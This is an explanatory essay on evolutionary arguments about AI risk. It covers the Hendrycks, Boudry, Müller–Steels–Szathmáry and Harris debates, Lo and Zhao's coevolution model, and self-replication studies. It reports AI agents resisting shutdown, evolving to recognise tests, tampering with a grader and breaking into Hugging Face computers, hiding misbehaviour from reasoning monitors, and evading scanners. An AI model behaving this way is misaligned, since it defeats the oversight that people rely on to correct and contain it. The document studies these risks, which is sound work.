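After Omohundro, people who feared advanced AI mostly argued from a machine's goals rather than from evolution. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, revived the Darwinian argument in March 2023. Companies were by then competing to sell AI systems to the public, so he could point to a real market in which some designs spread and others disappeared. Philosophers and biologists have since debated whether this is natural selection in any sense that should worry people.

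### Companies as selectors

Hendrycks claimed that competition may shape AI systems more than their designers' intentions do, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He called a system selfish if it pursues its own interests with little regard for people, whether or not it has feelings.

He found all three of Lewontin's conditions in the AI industry. Companies adapt their systems to different jobs and place different restrictions on them, so the systems vary. Developers build new systems out of old ones and copy their rivals' best designs, so traits last. And some designs win more customers and computing power than others.

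To explain why selfish systems would win, Hendrycks imagined one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent never to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first, plus illegal ones it can hide. It may seldom use them, but it does better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable. Agents that resist being switched off have a similar advantage. An agent that has embedded itself in a power grid or a payment system is hard to remove, so more agents of that kind remain. The companies also check their agents less and less, because after months without an error the checks look like a waste of money.

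Biologists explain much of the altruism in nature by kinship and the expectation of favours in return. Hendrycks doubted that either would protect people, because an AI's closest relatives are other AIs and people would have little to offer systems that do everything better.

Hendrycks also expected AI to evolve much faster than animals do, with millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime. If rule-bending and honest agents start in equal numbers, and the rule-bending ones spread 5 percent faster per generation, they will outnumber the honest ones about eleven to one after 50 generations. That takes 25 years if a new generation appears every six months, which gives courts and customers time to notice, but less than an hour if one appears every minute. Because the market can select products only as fast as people can judge them, Hendrycks's highest speeds apply only once AI systems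 are choosing which AI systems to copy.

His remedies were to design agents' motivations carefully, constrain what they can do, and set up institutions that reward cooperation. By his own argument, competition erodes the constraints, so the remedies depend mostly on the institutions. One of them, an "AI Leviathan", would be a group of cooperating AIs strong enough to restrain selfish ones, much like the law-abiding firms in Moravec's police clauses.

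### What breeders select for

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 with *The Selfish Machine?*. They accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argued that these are only a minimum. They relied on Godfrey-Smith's later idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Bacteria in a flask are a clear case. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and compete without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without varying.

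AI development looks marginal to them for four reasons:

- Nobody knows whether most of the variation would come from copying errors or from deliberate changes.
- Developers borrow methods from one another, so a system inherits from many sources and its family tree becomes a tangle.
- New systems often differ from old ones by large leaps, while evolution usually proceeds by small steps.
- Engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it.

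The last point matters most to their argument, because foresight lets people reject a trait before it spreads. The point about borrowing is less reassuring, because bacteria also borrow genes from one another, which is one of the main ways antibiotic resistance spreads.

Boudry and Friederich compared AI development to animal breeding. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an essay on the website Human Progress, Boudry argued that humans domesticate an animal by controlling its reproduction. People decide which dogs have puppies and usually don't breed those that attack humans, so dogs have become docile. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI companies likewise keep the systems that customers find helpful and obedient. In 1863, Butler had made nearly the opposite forecast, that people would become the machines' livestock.

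A breeder's choices protect only those whose interests the breeder considers. Boudry's essay, for example, mentions dogs that people bred to be aggressive towards other animals. Boudry and Friederich also compared AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two dangerous technologies that have developed under competition. Airlines have strong reasons to avoid crashes, which publicly kill their own customers. But if an AI agent helps its owner by quietly cheating strangers, the owner has a reason to keep it, as Vinge's argument about competition implies.

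Boudry and Friederich granted that selfish AI could evolve if superintelligent systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive. Selection could then favour the most dominant systems, which would resist reprogramming as people resist being killed. Boudry and Friederich thought this would gravely endanger human societies. They left instrumental goals outside the scope of their paper, so they did not address Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists its owner even though no selection has acted on it.

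### Evolvable AI

On 20 April 2026 the journal *PNAS* published "Evolvable AI", by the virus biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. In the abstract, they define evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They thought such systems might emerge soon.

The three authors distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Their examples of breeding include programs that repeatedly vary a language model's written instructions and keep the versions that work best. Ray's Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem. They conclude from decades of such experiments that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism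 and deception, even among very simple programs.

Experiments with Avida, a successor to Tierra, show that a breeder's test can produce deception. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993, and its programs earn extra processing time, and so copy themselves faster, by solving small problems such as adding two numbers. Ofria later described an experiment in which he had full control over which programs survived and tried to stop them from evolving faster copying. He tested every new mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again. Although the programs could not think or plan, they had evolved to recognize the test by its unchanging inputs and to stop copying themselves while it ran.

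Müller, Steels and Szathmáry rejected the comparison with livestock. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by Szathmáry's institution, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their reason. Developers select AI for intelligence, which affects people's ability to control it, whereas breeders have selected animals for traits such as milk yield that don't. A population also doesn't need great intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, has no mind but manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

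They expected AI to evolve faster than organisms for two reasons. A copy of an AI system can start with everything the original has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he developed at the forge. An AI system could also improve its design deliberately, without relying on chance mutations.

The centre adds in its summary that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some that people need to live. This ecological version of the argument depends on how much the needs of AI and humans overlap.

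The three authors also warned that any imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million self-copying programs are loose on the internet, along with 100 variants that the defenders' scanner can't detect. Both groups double in number each week, and the scanner then removes 99 percent of the programs it can detect.

| Week | Visible programs | Invisible programs |
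|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 8 | 800 |

The invisible variants go from one in 10,000 programs to almost the whole population in three weeks. With a weaker scanner that removes half of the visible programs, they would need about 13 weeks to become as numerous as the visible ones. Strong control therefore selects for evasion faster than weak control. But it also cuts the population from a million to about 800. If no invisible variant had existed at the start, strong control would have left 8 programs after three weeks and probably none after five.

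Müller and his co-authors concluded from this reasoning that people must keep absolute, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. They proposed restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material that somebody would have to track. But developers have already published many capable models for anyone to download and modify, and no authority can recall every copy. If only perfect control works, it is too late to control those models, though such control could still cover larger ones that developers have not released.

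### Boudry's reply and the answer to it

Boudry answered in *PNAS* in July with a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral". He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but disagreed about how close the danger was. In an essay for Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he also welcomed the paper's view that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence.

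In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the letter, Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems that Müller and his co-authors thought were moving closer to an ecosystem. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write modified versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry points out that its designers chose the tests, which are standard sets of programming problems. Agents leave descendants by scoring well on these tests, so people are still breeding them.

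He also denied that intelligence makes a system harder to control. Developers have selected chess programs for skill for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example is true but narrow, since a program that can only make legal moves has no way to escape control.

Müller and his co-authors had objected that no single breeder controls AI's development. Thousands of users modify published models, some platforms select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals select for skill at attack. Boudry replied that most domestication happened this way, through the separate decisions of thousands of farmers and dog owners. Dogs evolved in many directions because their owners wanted different things, and he thought the variety of AI users likewise made it less likely that one selfish type of AI would take over. If criminals bred harmful AI, he argued,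 the harm would come from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

That answers the claim that the selection is blind, but deliberate selection can still hurt people. Breeders also unintentionally select for traits they do not want. In 2025, users' ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter them. They were rewarding answers they liked, though few would have asked for flattery.

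Boudry expected that some AI systems would eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody released them on purpose. He predicted an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AIs hunting feral ones and neither side winning for good. He added that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, and a machine that did not need people would not have this limit. The limit is also weaker for parasites with many kinds of host. A fungus that people have spread around the world has probably wiped out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians, while surviving on species that tolerate it.

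In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that when some experts think society might collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that such reasoning ignores the harm of going without a technology, and blamed it for deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. He allowed that irreversible catastrophes might need a stricter rule. Even then, planning for the worst doesn't always favour restraint. I. J. Good thought humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so in his view waiting would lead to the worst outcome.

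The three authors also argued that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answered that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics and managed well. The comparison is weaker for AI systems used on a large scale, because a dog that bites is only a local problem. If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its tester can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. Unlike a dog, an AI system may also behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested.

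They disagreed most sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues held that deception, whether it evolved or arose in training, gives an AI leverage over people that it could use to gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry thought language models only appear to deceive. In his view, a moth's false eyespots are deceptive because they helped its ancestors survive, whereas a language model's lies do nothing for its own survival or reproduction and merely continue the kind of story people have told in its training data. He wrote that a language model will sit there "until the end of time" unless somebody asks it something.

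Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, supports him with a theory of where goals come from. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, and natural selection has given it drives, such as thirst, that make it act before it is too late. A language model produces things for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so it has no drive to protect itself or compete for resources. Heylighen also rejects instrumental goals, arguing that no computer could work out all the consequences of its actions in the real world. That seems too strong, because an agent can see in one step of reasoning, without a complete theory of the world, that it cannot finish a job after somebody switches it off.

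Events in 2026 did not fully support either side. During a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had started with a task from people, but they did not sit and wait. They also behaved this way without having to compete for survival. The incident is better evidence for Omohundro's argument that a goal is enough to cause trouble than for Hendrycks's argument.

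Boudry ended by endorsing a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which his opponents also wanted. They still disagree about whether people need to control the reproduction of all evolvable AI or only keep it from escaping.

### A tree of programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asked what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors while people decided which ones to run. In the usual mathematics of evolution, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might write a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore arranged all possible programs on an infinite tree, with branches leading from each program to the successors it might design and none leading back.

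The number of copies of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where yₘ(t) is the number of copies of program m now, and fₘ is its fitness, meaning the computing resources people give to its descendants. Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n as its successor. If one program has a fitness of 3 and designs successor A two-thirds of the time and successor B one-third of the time, it will leave two copies of A and one of B on average. People set f, but they have no say over Q, which depends only on how the programs work.

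Fitness does not have to rise in this model. A line of programs could keep designing worse successors until nobody runs them. To predict which lines will succeed, Harris defined a program's "lineage exponent" as the long-run geometric mean of its descendants' average fitness in each generation. A line whose fitness is always 2 and a line whose fitness alternates between 3 and 1 have the same arithmetic mean, but after ten generations the first has grown 1,024-fold and the second only 243-fold. A very fit program that designs poor successors will therefore eventually lose to a less fit program that designs good ones.

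Harris proved that fitness converges on the highest value any reachable program has if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps producing copies like itself. Suppose one locked copy has a fitness of 10, and 100 copies of a rival each have a fitness of 5. The locked line doubles relative to the rivals in every generation, so it overtakes them in the seventh.

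High fitness is good for people only if it coincides with what they want. Harris found that if the harm a program can do has a limit, human benefit converges on the level associated with maximum fitness. If the harm has no limit, the average outcome can be catastrophic even when nearly all programs are excellent. For example, if a dangerous type's share of the population halves every generation while the harm each copy does triples, the total harm grows by half each generation even as the type dies out.

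Harris's result about deception bears most directly on Hendrycks. If deceiving the human judges adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution will select for both. A program that scores 10 for ability and 3 for deception beats an honest one that scores 10 for ability, so honest programs lose out even though ability keeps improving. Boudry had denied that a language model has anything to gain by deceiving people, but in Harris's model its lineage gains computing power, the kind of feedback Boudry said was missing.

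Harris suggested letting programs reproduce according to their performance on a well-defined computational task, without human judgement. This would remove the reward for flattering a judge, but it would not stop a program from attacking the scoring system, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. It also could not select for kindness, because nobody knows how to score kindness objectively. Harris acknowledged that his programs cannot communicate or adapt to how people and other AIs behave.

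### Helping people as insurance

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly as long as they needed them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the financial economist Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, both at MIT, begin by quoting Butler and put his claim into a mathematical model. They distinguish aligned AI instances, which spend some of their resources on helping people, from self-directed ones, which spend everything on copying themselves.

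AIs' dependence on people is not enough to make natural selection favour the AIs that help them. If aligned AIs make people richer, and people then buy more computers, every AI benefits, including those that did nothing. Only the aligned AIs use up resources by helping, so the others outcompete them.

Lo and Zhao found that helping people can protect a lineage of AI systems from dying out. Copies of the same model share learned parameters and often run in the same data centres, so one fault can stop them all at once. If people then restore the instances that have been useful to them, a lineage with some helpers survives.

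A small example shows how this works. In a normal year a self-directed instance leaves three copies, and an aligned one leaves only one. One year in ten, the whole lineage fails. People restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. If a fraction f of a lineage is aligned, it multiplies over ten years by

(3 − 2f)⁹ × f.

| Aligned share | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (extinct after the failure) |
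| 5 percent | about 725-fold |
| 15 percent | about 1,144-fold |
| All | 1 (no growth) |

The best share is 15 percent. A lineage with this mixture outgrows both wholly selfish and wholly helpful lineages, even though none of its members has reasoned about human welfare. If the lineage failed every other year, the best share would be 75 percent.

Keeping some instances aligned no longer works as insurance if people restore the wrong ones. In this example, if self-directed instances come back even one-seventh as often as aligned ones, the best aligned share falls to zero, whether people restore them by mistake or the machines repair themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that, in their model, selection favours no help at all when human targeting falls below a certain accuracy. They prove the same for self-repair above a certain level, even if people never make a mistake.

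Both conditions tend to weaken over time. Lineages can gain by investing in their own repair, which makes them less dependent on people. Even if they don't, an AI population can grow so large that people can restore only a small part of it. Checking which AIs have behaved well takes effort, and everyone benefits whether or not they checked, so people are tempted to leave the work to others.

Partial alignment does not guarantee human survival either. In the model, a lineage that is 15 percent helpful is otherwise self-directed, and self-directed activity harms people more as AI becomes more abundant. Where AI can grow without people, human decline and falling helpfulness can reinforce each other. Fewer people can restore fewer machines, so AI gains less by helping them, helps less, and the human population falls further. Where AI cannot restore itself, its numbers fall along with the human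 population, and under the model's assumptions it never drives people to extinction. Butler's reassurance therefore holds in the case he described, where machines need people, but fails if machines can reproduce without help, a possibility he mentioned only in passing.

Punishing selfish machines does not reliably solve the problem. If judges make mistakes, moderate penalties favour real compliance, but very strong ones favour looking compliant or evading the judges. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it.

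The model treats humans and AI as separate populations, as almost everyone had since Butler's first letter. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that the two might eventually merge. They compare this to the union of two microbes that produced complex cells, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. If neither partner could reproduce alone, selection would act on the pair, and AI that harmed its people would harm itself. Butler's "machinate mammal" was a comic version of this idea, which Rainey and Hochberg treat as speculative.

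### What AI systems can copy and inherit

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argued that regulators cannot tell a breeder setting from an ecosystem without something to measure. It proposed checking each AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to it persist, whether it can vary, whether something selects among the variants, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers.

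Several of these already exist in some form. Agents can revise their own instructions and keep memories from one task to the next, and users constantly select among them. Many agents can also browse the web and run commands, but people still do most of the copying.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models in controlled settings on some of the separate tasks they would have to perform to copy themselves. It reported that success rates rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. In the real world, a model would have to complete several such tasks in a row without anyone noticing, and the institute did not think the models of 2025 could do this. If a model succeeded at each of five tasks 60 percent of the time, independently, it would complete all five in about 8 percent of attempts. If it succeeded at each 90 percent of the time, it would complete all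 five in 59 percent of attempts.

Müller and colleagues pointed to newer experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that this ability had not evolved, but thought it could make an ecosystem possible.

Evolution requires copies that differ. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life, points out that a model that copies its own file makes a perfect copy, so a population of such copies can spread but not evolve. He tested whether tiny language models in a sealed environment could reproduce with heritable variation. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of a model's 20 offspring were exact copies, and the rest had errors that prevented them from reproducing. When he added material that had no function, a harmless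 error appeared there, and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited it. Such models then improved under selection and adapted to narrow conditions.

Hintze's small models therefore meet Lewontin's conditions fully, without a human deciding how each offspring should differ. A large model that reproduced by training its offspring would need billions of words or word fragments and days of computing. The offspring would inherit only part of its knowledge, and somebody would probably notice the expense. Hintze considered this technically and economically infeasible for now. He did not test a less expensive method, in which a model copies itself exactly and then trains the copy a little further.

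He also found that selection lowers the rate of copying errors, since most errors do harm. A language model, unlike an organism, can eliminate them, and it then stops evolving. This fits Omohundro's expectation that a machine with a goal would check its copies for mistakes, and Yudkowsky's that accurate copying would prevent evolution. A feral AI might spread widely without changing. It would still be dangerous if it was dangerous when it escaped, but it would not evolve, as bacteria do, to become harder to catch.

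Variation by design has no such limit, and according to Harris, AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation. In Hintze's own study, one of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code and ran every experiment, while he gave it instructions and checked the results. In his model, Harris goes further and assumes that AI does all the designing. He also assumes that people decide which systems get computing power, and this is still largely true of the biggest models.

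Rana and Singh wanted developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing which instructions, memories and modified models each version came from. These records would help to trace a dangerous trait to its source. They would also let biologists measure how faithfully AI systems pass on their traits and how many descendants each variant leaves, the two quantities needed to predict how fast a population will change with Price's equation. Rana and Singh also proposed fixed limits, such as barring AI systems from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision.
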